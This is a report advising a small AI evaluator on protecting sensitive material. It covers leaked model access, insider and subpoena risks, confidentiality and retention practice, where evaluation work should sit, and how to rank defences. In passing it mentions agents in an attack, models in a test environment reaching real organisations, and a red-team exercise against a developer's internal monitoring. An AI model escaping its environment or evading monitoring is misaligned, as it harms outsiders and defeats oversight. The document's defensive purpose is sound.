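In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release, and offered it to about fifty organisations so they could secure their own systems. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos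 AI model* (2026) covers Anthropic's response and more of Bloomberg's findings, which are supported by different amounts of evidence.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems | Anthropic |
| Anthropic had no sign that the activity went beyond the supplier or affected its own systems | Anthropic |
| Forum members used the model from launch day and regularly afterwards | Bloomberg, from an unnamed person, documents, screenshots and a live demonstration |
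| One member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that member's login | Bloomberg's reporting |
| The group located the model with the help of details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company | Bloomberg's reporting |
| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's unnamed source |

Anthropic therefore confirmed that it was investigating and where it was looking, but not who got in or how. The demonstration is fairly good evidence that outsiders had the model. The account of how they got in is less well supported, because the demonstration doesn't show whose login they used. If that account is right, the access came from an organisation that does work like Fernhill's.

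The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape notice. The usage alerts METR added after the March theft might have missed such users, since those alerts are triggered by unusual volume. Fernhill can instead make logins harder to lend. If a contractor's account works only on a laptop that Fernhill supplies, friends would need the laptop to use it. The account should also expire automatically on the contract's last day.

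The number of people with access matters too. David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people could probably use Mythos across the organisations that had it, and called a leak bound to happen (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports his comments). Suppose each of 2,000 people has a one-in-1,000 chance of lending out access in a year. The chance that at least one does so is

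1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 86%

For three researchers on a Fernhill project, the same calculation gives about 0.3%. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, and three badly chosen people could still pose a greater risk than 2,000 careful ones, but a short access list protects Fernhill at almost no cost.

### Staff, applicants and leavers

A small organisation has fewer people who might leak, but each of them usually has access to more sensitive material. At Fernhill, the engineer administers every system and nobody checks her work. Fernhill can make the director a second administrator and have the system email the director whenever anyone opens the restricted store or changes who has access to it. This record would also help clear the engineer if something leaked.

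Someone who wants to recruit a researcher will probably begin with an ordinary offer, such as a paid consulting call or article on AI policy. The researcher may not realise what the recruiter wants until the third or fourth payment. Fernhill should ask staff to tell the director about any paid outside work before they accept it. The same rule would cover offers from people who want to trade on Fernhill's findings.

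Officials can pressure a researcher by threatening relatives abroad, and login rules can't prevent this. Keeping people with family in certain countries off sensitive projects would be unfair and in many places illegal, and it would teach staff to hide the threats Fernhill needs to hear about. The director can instead promise that anyone under pressure will keep their job and can move to other work while Fernhill takes advice. Restricting access to the pathogen finding also limits what a researcher can be forced to reveal.

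False applicants are a better-documented problem. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. The company's security software flagged the new employee's laptop when it began loading malware. Background checks, which METR also runs, show whether a named person has a clean record, but not whether the applicant is that person. Fernhill should meet each new hire in person before handing over a laptop, and should look up referees' phone numbers itself. Trial tasks should use only public models.

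Departing staff are the most ordinary risk, because people move easily between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at UK AISI before she returned to OpenAI. Such moves are usually harmless, but a researcher who leaves Fernhill for one of its two developers may know the other's secrets.

Fernhill should not count on the courts if departing staff take its secrets. xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information. *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The judge found that xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI.

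An organisation can do more to protect itself before a staff member leaves than after. A researcher who accepts a job at a developer should tell the director that day and lose access to rival developers' material immediately, without waiting for the notice period to end. On the last day, the engineer closes every account on the person's list and replaces any credential they shared with others.

### METR's confidentiality practice

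Most people who leak do not intend to. METR aims its confidentiality policy mainly at leaks in conversation and through its computer systems. It sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". The last two columns of the table below are judgments.

| Practice | Leak it prevents | Leak that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The level appears as a prefix on chat channels and documents | Someone shares an item without realising it is sensitive | The author chose the wrong level |
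| Documents need an explicit marking before anyone can share them outside | A stray link sent to an outsider | Someone retypes or photographs the text |
| Each unreleased model has an animal codename, such as "playful-panda" | Overheard talk, a glimpsed screen, a revealing file name | An outsider matches dates to a later release |
| Only researchers on an evaluation can generate and see the model's answers | One careless colleague or stolen account exposes every project | Somebody on the project |
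| The project's code sits in a private copy | Colleagues or intruders learn about the model from changes to the code | A change copied back into the public code |
| New staff practise on live mock questions | A slip under friendly or persistent questioning | Situations nobody rehearsed |
| METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews them | The same slip happening again | Slips that nobody reports |

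METR's staff use the codename even when both speakers know which model it stands for, and by default they call the developer "playful-panda lab". This means nobody has to judge mid-sentence whether people at the next table can hear, though it seems pedantic in private.

Mock questioning helps staff avoid revealing facts through a denial, one of the slips METR warns about. If a journalist asks a Fernhill researcher about a company's new model, she has to give the same reply whether or not she is testing it. This feels rude when the honest answer is a harmless no. Practice makes it easier, and METR's policy includes standard replies.

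METR also tells staff to base comments about developers on public information and to avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to some ability. A listener who knows that METR tests unreleased models could take such a remark as inside information about them. The drawback is that researchers sometimes have to stay out of debates they understand better than anyone else present.

A log of confidentiality lapses depends on people reporting their own mistakes. METR encourages this by providing a chat channel for possible lapses and praising people who handle confidences carefully. Each entry should describe the type of lapse but leave out the secret itself, so that anyone who steals the log doesn't also get the secrets.

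Three classification levels, rather than six, would be enough for Fernhill's twelve people. Public, staff and project would match the files it publishes and the two stores its engineer is setting up. Codenames won't hide much from colleagues, who can see who works with whom, but they take little effort and protect conversations on trains. The mock questioning takes an hour for each new employee, and the policy specialist should go first because they talk to journalists most.

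### People inside developers who confide in evaluators

Fernhill's notes of conversations with developers' employees scored 9 because a leak could get someone fired. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 shows how that can happen even when talking to an evaluator is part of the person's job.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak from its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

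OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or to Hugging Face.

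Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three's letter of 8 October to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, says that OpenAI was still writing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it and kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told OpenAI within minutes. All three deny leaking to The Information, which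 had published an article about how hard OpenAI's newest models were to monitor.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the three have an interest in their own version. OpenAI had earlier dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but that work has continued. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its staff and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI's remaining staff now speak less freely to METR.

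If OpenAI is right, METR may have received things that an employee had no permission to share. If the researchers are right, an employee acting in good faith can lose his job because the rules were unclear. Fernhill can reduce both risks by asking each developer, before a project starts, to put in writing who may talk to Fernhill, about what, and who decides in doubtful cases. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for similar rules for its own staff.

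Fernhill should hold conversations under such an agreement through the agreed channel and keep complete, dated records of them. If a developer later accuses one of its employees of oversharing, the records could show that the topic was permitted.

If someone at the developer tells Fernhill's researcher more than the agreement allows, she should not accept documents, because doing so might breach Fernhill's own contract with the developer. She should suggest that the person see a lawyer before going further, since whistleblower laws usually protect only certain disclosures to certain recipients. They should not talk over the developer's email or chat, and an embedded assessor should not keep notes of such a conversation on a developer's laptop, because the developer can search all of these. Only one person at Fernhill should know the source's name, and that person should not write it down.

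She also should not promise more than Fernhill can deliver. A court can question her under oath, so keeping a name only in her memory makes it harder to obtain but does not guarantee that it stays secret. Requests for names can also come from people who want to hold a developer to account. In August 2026 Alabama's attorney general opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Only OpenAI received the order, but an evaluator that kept a list of worried employees could receive a similar one.

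### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits in 2025

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence, and a company in a lawsuit can have one served on people outside the case. During Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its conversion into a for-profit company, at least seven nonprofits that had criticised OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

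The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and its only employee, Tyler Johnston, each received a 15-page subpoena from OpenAI. The organisation's income had been below $75,000 in the previous year. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, published by The Verge, that OpenAI wanted a list of all its funders, with dates and amounts, and every document about OpenAI's governance and structure, including confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees. According to Futurism, Johnston later said that OpenAI had asked about every former employee he had spoken to and what they had discussed.

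Nathan Calvin of Encode, a three-person policy group, was sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena. The subpoena covered, among other things, Encode's communications about SB 53, a California law on AI transparency that Encode had supported.

Recipients called this intimidation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors, and that using a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure (The Decoder, *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*). The wording of the requests is not in dispute, because Kwon published it himself (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI #15*, a strongly critical commentary). OpenAI's motive is harder to establish, because a question about Musk's funding fits Kwon's explanation but a request for all communications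 about a state law fits it poorly.

*OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reports that in August 2025 a judge in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reconsidered how much evidence the company could demand after seeing the scope of its requests. The article also reports that a magistrate judge blocked further inquiries into Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and into Meta's role. A jury later threw out the lawsuit, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

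Johnston's lawyer told him that he did not have to produce everything, and Field reported that he had so far avoided producing it all. Answering or fighting a subpoena costs money. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, and every insurer refused him.

None of the nonprofits named in these reports tests unreleased models, so the episode is only a partial precedent. But an evaluator's records would interest a litigant more. If Fernhill's two developers sued each other, each might demand Fernhill's transcripts of the other's model. Fernhill should therefore ask for insurance quotes and choose a lawyer before anyone it works with is sued. A subpoena can arrive by email, as Johnston's did, so staff should forward the email to the lawyer unopened in case it is from an impostor.

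Legal demands can cover personal records too. In a separate case, a court ordered the production of a journal kept by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The New York Times also won an order covering direct messages sent on X by OpenAI and Microsoft employees (SDNY Blog's *Magistrate Judge Wang State Law Prohibiting Employers Access to Employees Social Media*). OpenAI and Microsoft were defendants, and courts usually require less of outsiders to a case. Still, a court could order a Fernhill researcher to hand over a private diary that records a source's doubts.

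### Retention rules and the duty to preserve

A subpoena cannot obtain a record that Fernhill deleted under a routine rule before anyone had reason to want it. Suppose researchers write five notes a week about conversations with developers' staff. After a year, a subpoena would reach 260 notes if they kept everything, but about 21 if they deleted each note after 30 days.

Fernhill can't simply delete everything quickly, because other researchers need to check its results and investigators need logs of thefts that come to light late. A schedule might look like this:

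| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes of conversations with developers' staff | 30 days, then a summary without names | Mainly useful while writing the report |
| Staff chat | 90 days | Most of it is out of date by then |
| Superseded drafts | 90 days after publication | The developer may question an edit |
| Logs of logins and model requests | One year | Thefts can go unnoticed for months |
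| Transcripts and scores behind published results | Five years | Others may challenge the findings |

A contract with a developer may set different retention periods, so the lawyer should check the retention schedule against both contracts. Software should do the deleting, since staff will forget, and the rule should cover backups.

**Fernhill must stop deleting relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation.** Under US law, this duty can begin before anyone files a case or sends a subpoena, for example when a developer's lawyer sends a threatening letter. It covers automatic as well as deliberate deletion. Courts can penalise an organisation that fails to preserve relevant records, and destroying them to obstruct an investigation can be a crime. Other countries have their own rules, so Fernhill needs legal advice for each country where it works.

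The timing of the schedule therefore matters. A rule that is routine if Fernhill adopts it in a quiet year and follows it consistently would look like concealment if adopted a week after a threatening letter. An organisation may have to explain its deletions in detail, as Alabama's order requires OpenAI to identify who destroyed each missing document, when, how and why.

Evaluators that investigate incidents may reach this point sooner than they expect. METR and Redwood studied the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face attack weeks before or after lawyers and officials began asking about it, and an evaluator in that position should call its lawyer on the day it agrees to investigate. At Fernhill, the director would then do the following:

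1. Call the lawyer before replying to anyone. Under US federal rules, the recipient of a subpoena for documents usually has at most 14 days to object in writing.
2. Have the engineer suspend automatic deletion in email, chat, shared documents and backups. Staff must also turn off disappearing messages, which they use on Signal to limit the damage from spyware, and stop wiping travel phones.
3. Tell all staff in writing what to keep, including relevant messages on personal accounts.
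4. Check whether a contract requires Fernhill to warn the developer, which may want to object to the disclosure itself.
5. Let the lawyer negotiate a narrower request and rules on who may read what Fernhill hands over.

Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* (2025), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends offering to limit a broad demand by period, place or group of users. It says courts will accept reasonable, well-documented compromises. Fernhill, for example, might offer the transcripts of one model from one month, with employees' names removed.

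A hold also increases what a thief could take from Fernhill, because notes that it would have deleted pile up for months or years. The engineer should move them to an encrypted archive that only the director and the lawyer can open. Duane Morris suggests recording how much an organisation is preserving and at what cost, since those figures help it argue for ending the obligation. Fernhill can resume its ordinary deletion schedule once the lawyer confirms in writing that the hold is over.

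## Deciding whether sensitive access should stay with the developer

A thief cannot copy a transcript from Fernhill if Fernhill never stored it, and a litigant who wanted the transcript would usually have to ask the developer. Not holding sensitive material is therefore the most complete defence a small group has, and it needs almost no upkeep. It makes most sense for material that came from the developer, which has a copy anyway, so a second copy at an evaluator only gives thieves another place to steal it from. The drawback is that Fernhill's researchers would then work on the computers of the company they are judging, under its rules.

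### Four places to do the work

An evaluator can query a model from its own systems with an API key. It can use a remote session, in which a researcher's computer shows the screen of a machine at the developer and sends back keystrokes. It can also send researchers to a supervised room where the material stays, or place staff inside the developer for weeks or months as embedded assessors. The entries below are judgments and assume that the attacker has broken into the evaluator, not the developer.

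| Arrangement | What the attacker gains | What stays out of reach | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys on the evaluator's systems | Every stored transcript, and use of the model until someone revokes the key | The developer's internal documents | Requests to the model, unless it agrees not to store them |
| Remote session | Whatever researchers open while the attacker watches, and perhaps control of the session | Bulk copies, if the session blocks file transfer | Every command and every file opened |
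| Supervised room | Dates, names and any notes that staff took away | Everything in the room | Which documents the evaluator reads |
| Embedded staff | Drafts, calendars and messages on the evaluator's own accounts | The developer's systems, if staff reach them only from its devices | All work on its devices |

Suppose Fernhill keeps 5,000 transcripts with hidden reasoning in its restricted store. An intruder there could copy them all within minutes. If the transcripts stayed with the developer instead and a researcher opened 40 a day, an intruder who watched her screen for three working weeks would see 600, or 12%. An intruder who controlled her laptop could open more during a live session, but a developer with staff on duty at night could notice someone opening 500 files in an hour, which Fernhill could not.

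Unlike an ordinary API key, a remote session also creates a path into the developer's network. A separate laptop, supplied by the developer and never used for Fernhill's accounts, closes most of that path. OpenAI will supply on-site devices to Transluce's staff.

None of these arrangements protects what people remember.

### The secure-room proposal

Charnock and colleagues list on-site document review rooms, escorts, visitor screening and reports of security events among the safeguards that other industries use routinely. To use such a room at an AI developer, evaluators might leave their phones outside, read training records on a computer with no network connection, and take away only notes that an employee had checked.

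A room like this works well for documents that someone needs to read once, such as a description of a training process or an internal incident report, but badly for testing a model, which can require thousands of attempts and the evaluator's own software.

Supervision is a more serious problem, because whoever checks the evaluator's notes learns what the evaluator suspects and can remove an awkward observation before anyone else sees it. The developer and evaluator can limit this by agreeing on a short list of what the checker may remove, such as model sizes and customer names, and by choosing a checker from outside the team under assessment.

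Rooms also take up the developer's time. Charnock and colleagues warn that the few employees who know how to run such safeguards may be too busy, and suggest that the company appoint one person to coordinate the visit.

Secure enclaves might eventually serve some of the same purposes. These protected areas of a computer could run an evaluator's test without showing either side the other's secrets. According to Charnock and colleagues, they still need every party to be online at once and must become more efficient at large computations.

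### Who wants what

Researchers who want rigorous audits argue for deeper access. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to miss fewer dangerous abilities if they have access to a model's internals and the developer's own test results. More time to repeat and debug tests also helps evaluators avoid reporting dangers that do not exist.

Charnock and colleagues accept that deep access carries risks. An evaluator that can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to defeat those filters. They consider leaks unlikely and think familiar safeguards can probably contain the risks. Their evidence comes largely from other industries, so this expectation is reasonable but untested.

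Developers cite theft as a reason to limit sensitive access. Anthropic says it cannot publish some information, including on computing and training. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gives testers models meant for release by default, and provides helpful-only models or non-public information under strict security when a test requires them.

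There is little public evidence that thieves have taken such secrets through evaluators. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the theft of training know-how with the case of an insider at a developer, a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of taking details of the company's AI supercomputing centres. But as with state break-ins, a lack of public cases is only weak evidence that such thefts haven't happened.

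In the RUSI study, Hurel and colleagues take a position between restricting access and opening it. They argue that developers restrict access out of general worry when risks are poorly mapped, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. They reject blanket restrictions and want protections that match the risks of each kind of test. They also warn that access which looks harmless can help an attacker reach something worse.

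How deeply an evaluator can examine a model is a separate choice from where the evaluator works. METR, for example, obtained employee-like access at Anthropic while working on Anthropic's equipment. Working on the developer's equipment reduces the risk of theft and can deepen the evaluation. The remaining disagreement is about how much control the developer should have over the evaluator's work.

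### What the developer can do to the work

A developer that logs every file and test on its machines could work out what Fernhill suspects before Fernhill has written anything. It could then prepare a rebuttal or train the model to pass the test Fernhill used. None of the embedded evaluators has reported this, but they might not be able to tell if it happened.

A developer that controls access can narrow the scope of an assessment. Apollo Research had announced a pilot with OpenAI covering training, evaluations and internal use, but in early December 2026 its head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers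 at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the contract. Fernhill can make a similar dispute less likely by naming in its contracts the models, training runs and types of record it may examine.

**The developer can end the access.** The four companies in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* exercise could withdraw at any point. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also doubts METR's independence for other reasons, including its staff's social ties to AI company employees. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced METR's new terms, but its objection about revocation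 still applies under them.

European rules offer evaluators a little more support. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to giving outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources". Hurel and colleagues note that "sufficient" has no agreed definition.

### Redaction and delay

The terms that evaluators and developers have published differ most in whether the developer can block a report and in what the evaluator may tell readers about material removed from it.

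| Terms | Can the developer block publication? | What it can cut | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review for Anthropic, on older terms | Yes | Any part | METR disclosed that Anthropic had cut nothing |
| METR's high-access work at Anthropic | No | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether findings depended significantly on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Only findings that rest on unconfirmed staff conversations | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |
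| Transluce at OpenAI | Only results on internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | Yes, because publication needs written approval | Confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models | Little, because the contract terms are themselves confidential |

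*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the source for the older Anthropic terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who wrote it, made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback and kept all their conclusions. The high-access terms include no veto, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reported. But those terms are METR's, and Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and narrower rights to publish.

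METR has already disagreed with its host under those terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's right to redact did not prevent METR from publishing this.

However, readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic cut parts of the assessment that METR published the same day. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and explained that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read that evidence differently.

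As a partial remedy, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes about access or redactions there too. People other than the managers who asked for the redactions will therefore see the full evidence, but they are still part of OpenAI's governance.

OpenAI can also ask its embedded assessors to delay publication, which could matter a great deal near a release. If Fernhill finished a report a week before a model came out and agreed to wait 30 days, customers would use the model for more than three weeks before they could read the report. Fernhill should negotiate a maximum delay and an exception for findings that people need to protect themselves.

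Under the 2025 excerpts, the evaluator's own work product is OpenAI's confidential information, and in some cases OpenAI "licenses back" the right to use it. An evaluator that signed such a clause might not own its analysis. OpenAI published the excerpts as illustrations, and its later pilots have looser terms, but Fernhill's lawyer should still look for similar wording in any contract.

### RUSI's controls and who carries them out

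Hurel and colleagues divide security measures into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both. They base the measures on six principles from ordinary security practice. The table applies those principles to a small evaluator working by remote session, and how it divides the tasks between the two sides is a matter of judgment.

| Principle | Developer's job | Evaluator's job |
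|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: each login opens only what the task needs | Open only the models and records named in the contract | Ask for the narrowest login that can answer the question |
| Need-to-know: only people on the project learn its details | Tell few employees what the evaluator is testing | Name the project's researchers and keep others out |
| Data minimisation: share and keep as little as possible | Remove customers' data before sharing records | Take away only what the report will use |
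| Time-bound access: permission ends on a set date | Make accounts switch off automatically | Report anyone who leaves the project the same day |
| Assume breach: plan as if an attacker is already inside | Log sessions and limit what one login can reach | Report a suspected theft immediately |
| Proportionality: stricter rules for greater dangers | Reserve the heaviest restrictions for the most dangerous material | Accept stricter rules for model internals than for simple questions |

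The developer and Fernhill both need a role in enforcing time limits on access, because only the developer can close an account on its systems and only Fernhill knows when a researcher has left. Hurel and colleagues treat stolen logins and leftover access as risks that affect every kind of evaluation. One of their examples is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of instructions for fine-tuning work open to anyone, though nobody found evidence of misuse.

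If the work stays with the developer, the developer handles most of the technical jobs, which suits a group with only half an engineer's time. Fernhill should still ask for a monthly list of its open accounts, because a developer can forget to close one.

### A rule for each kind of item

For each item, Fernhill can ask whether the developer already has it, and whether the evaluation would suffer if the developer could read, change or withhold it.

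- If the developer has the item and its control would do no harm, leave the item there.
- If Fernhill created the item and the developer's control would do harm, keep it at Fernhill.
- If the developer has the item but might have a reason to change or withhold it, leave the full record there and keep proof of what it contained.

A file's fingerprint, or hash, can provide that proof. It is a short string computed from the file that changes if even one letter of the file changes, and nobody can rebuild a long transcript from it. At the end of each day, Fernhill's researcher could compute a fingerprint for every transcript, and both sides could sign the list. If the developer later produced an altered transcript, its fingerprint would not match. Fingerprints do not stop a developer from deleting files, so the contract should require the developer to keep the transcripts for the five years in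 Fernhill's retention schedule.

| Fernhill's item | Priority | Where it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous finding | 9 | With the developer, plus one encrypted disk in the lawyer's safe |
| Notes of conversations with developers' staff | 9, or 6 without names | Fernhill only |
| Other transcripts with hidden reasoning | 6 | With the developer; fingerprints at Fernhill |
| Held-out questions and scoring code | 6 | Fernhill only |
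| Draft report | 6 | Conclusions at Fernhill, confidential evidence on the developer's machine |
| API keys for unreleased models | 4 | Mostly replaced by remote sessions |

Fernhill has already reported the pathogen finding, so its researchers no longer need the prompts every day. But Fernhill still needs to be able to prove what it found, because a company with a release approaching may be tempted to play a problem down. If the contract allows, the lawyer can store the disk while the director keeps the password, so neither can read it alone.

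An ordinary staff login now gives access to two items that score 9. If Fernhill moved the finding out of the shared documents and removed names from the notes, the same login would give access to nothing that scores above 6. No other change would reduce the potential harm to Fernhill from a successful phishing email as much.

A researcher who typed the held-out questions into a remote session would be giving them to the developer. Fernhill can instead keep one limited key for question-and-answer tests, receive only the model's final answers, and score them on its own machine. The developer would still receive the questions, so Fernhill should ask it not to store them. OpenAI has agreed to this for some evaluators. If the developer refuses, Fernhill should use a fresh batch of questions once and then retire it.

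Embedding would suit Fernhill only on a small scale. METR and Apollo each sent six people. If Fernhill did that, it would have one researcher left for everything else, including the other developer's project. Sending two people for a few weeks is more realistic. Two are better than one because each can confirm what the other heard, and a lone visitor is easier to pressure.

### What Fernhill must always keep

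Fernhill should imagine that a developer ends its access tonight. It would need to be able to publish its conclusions tomorrow and explain how confident it is in them. It should therefore keep on its own systems:

- its conclusions, with the reasons in as much detail as the contract allows;
- its own working notes, without the developer's confidential details;
- a list of what it asked to see, and what the developer refused;
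- a description of each cut the developer requested, without the secret itself;
- a copy of the contract.

Transluce plans to publish its own list of requests and refusals. The list takes little effort to keep and lets readers judge how much the evaluator could have missed.

An embedded team can update this record every Friday in a short memo to Fernhill's director. The contract should state that the memo may leave the building without the developer's approval, as long as it contains nothing on an agreed list of secrets. The director should not accept a contract that requires the developer to approve the conclusions. If a developer insists on this approval, Fernhill can still do the work as private advice, but it should not let the developer publicly call it an independent evaluation.

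## Choosing defences a small staff can keep running

Leaving developers' material on developers' machines saves Fernhill's engineer some work, but she still has to run everything else. She spends half her time on security, about 80 hours a month. Every defence in Fernhill's threat model helps against something, but she cannot maintain them all equally well, so she needs to know which attacks each one would have stopped and how many hours it takes to maintain.

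### What would have stopped the known attacks

The table applies Fernhill's defences to twelve incidents. The verdicts are judgments made in hindsight, and they cover only attacks that somebody discovered.

| Attack | Would have stopped it | Would have limited the damage | Would have done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login pages (GLITTER CARP, Dark Basin) | Hardware keys | Keeping less in email and shared documents | Blocking outside apps |
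| Request to authorise an app (SEQUIN CARP) | Blocking unapproved apps | Monthly audit of apps | Hardware keys, a new password |
| App-specific passwords (Giles) | Switching them off | Keeping less in email | Hardware keys |
| Files that hand over the computer (TA415) | A call to the supposed sender | Keeping less on laptops | Hardware keys, software updates |
| Spyware through iMessage (the Serbian student) | Probably a prompt update | Keeping work off phones | Hardware keys, encrypted messaging |
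| Malicious advertisements (Al Jazeera) | Probably an ad blocker | Keeping less on laptops | Hardware keys, careful clicking |
| Police taking a phone (Mwangi) | Nothing | Carrying a phone with little on it | Hardware keys |
| Key on a researcher's server (METR, March) | Private network, or a proxy that holds the key | Spending limits, usage alerts | Hardware keys, approved laptops |
| Bug in a public site (METR, May) | Publishing plain files from a separate account | Filing sensitive output correctly | Hardware keys |
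| Key from an unused account (Comet) | Closing the account | Spending limits on the stored keys | Hardware keys |
| Lent login (Mythos, if Bloomberg's account is right) | Probably a login tied to one laptop | An expiry date on the account | Alerts on unusual volume |
| Models reaching real organisations (Irregular's environment) | Closing the internet connection and checking it | Automatic shutdown at the first outside connection | Telling the model it was offline |

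Hardware keys would clearly have stopped only one of the twelve attacks. They are still worth buying, because fake login pages are the attack Fernhill is most likely to face, but an evaluator that relied on keys alone would be vulnerable to most of these attacks. Keeping less material where an intruder could reach it would have limited the damage in half of the cases, whatever technique the attacker used.

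The TA415 emails are the hardest phishing case to address by changing a setting. The group used an ordinary feature of a code editor, so neither updates nor login rules would have helped. Against emails like these, Fernhill depends on a researcher phoning to check before opening the file.

### Harm prevented per hour

To compare defences, the engineer can estimate how much harm each one prevents in a year and divide by the hours it takes:

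points per 100 hours = 100 × priority × chance × share prevented ÷ (set-up hours + 12 × monthly hours)

The priority is the score, out of 9, of the most sensitive item the defence protects. The chance is the probability that the kind of attack it guards against would succeed within a year if Fernhill had no defences. The share is the part of the harm the defence would prevent. For hardware keys, 9 × 30% × 90% gives 2.43 points a year. The keys take 16 hours to set up and an hour a month afterwards, or 28 hours in the first year, so they score 8.7 points per 100 hours.

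Every number in the next table is an estimate, and the probabilities are little better than guesses. Isolated test machines get a priority of 9 because a model that attacks strangers can do serious harm that Fernhill cannot undo.

| Defence | Priority | Yearly chance | Share prevented | Set-up hours | Monthly hours | Points per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware keys as the only second step | 9 | 30% | 90% | 16 | 1 | 8.7 |
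| Approval for outside apps; app passwords and device linking off | 9 | 20% | 80% | 7 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Pathogen finding off phones and shared documents; no names in notes | 9 | 40% | 33% | 8 | 1 | 5.9 |
| Second-channel check on requests | 9 | 40% | 20% | 4 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Closing leavers' and unused accounts | 9 | 5% | 90% | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Two data stores and a weekly search | 9 | 20% | 70% | 28 | 2 | 2.4 |
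| Prompt updates for computers, servers and phones | 9 | 25% | 70% | 8 | 5 | 2.3 |
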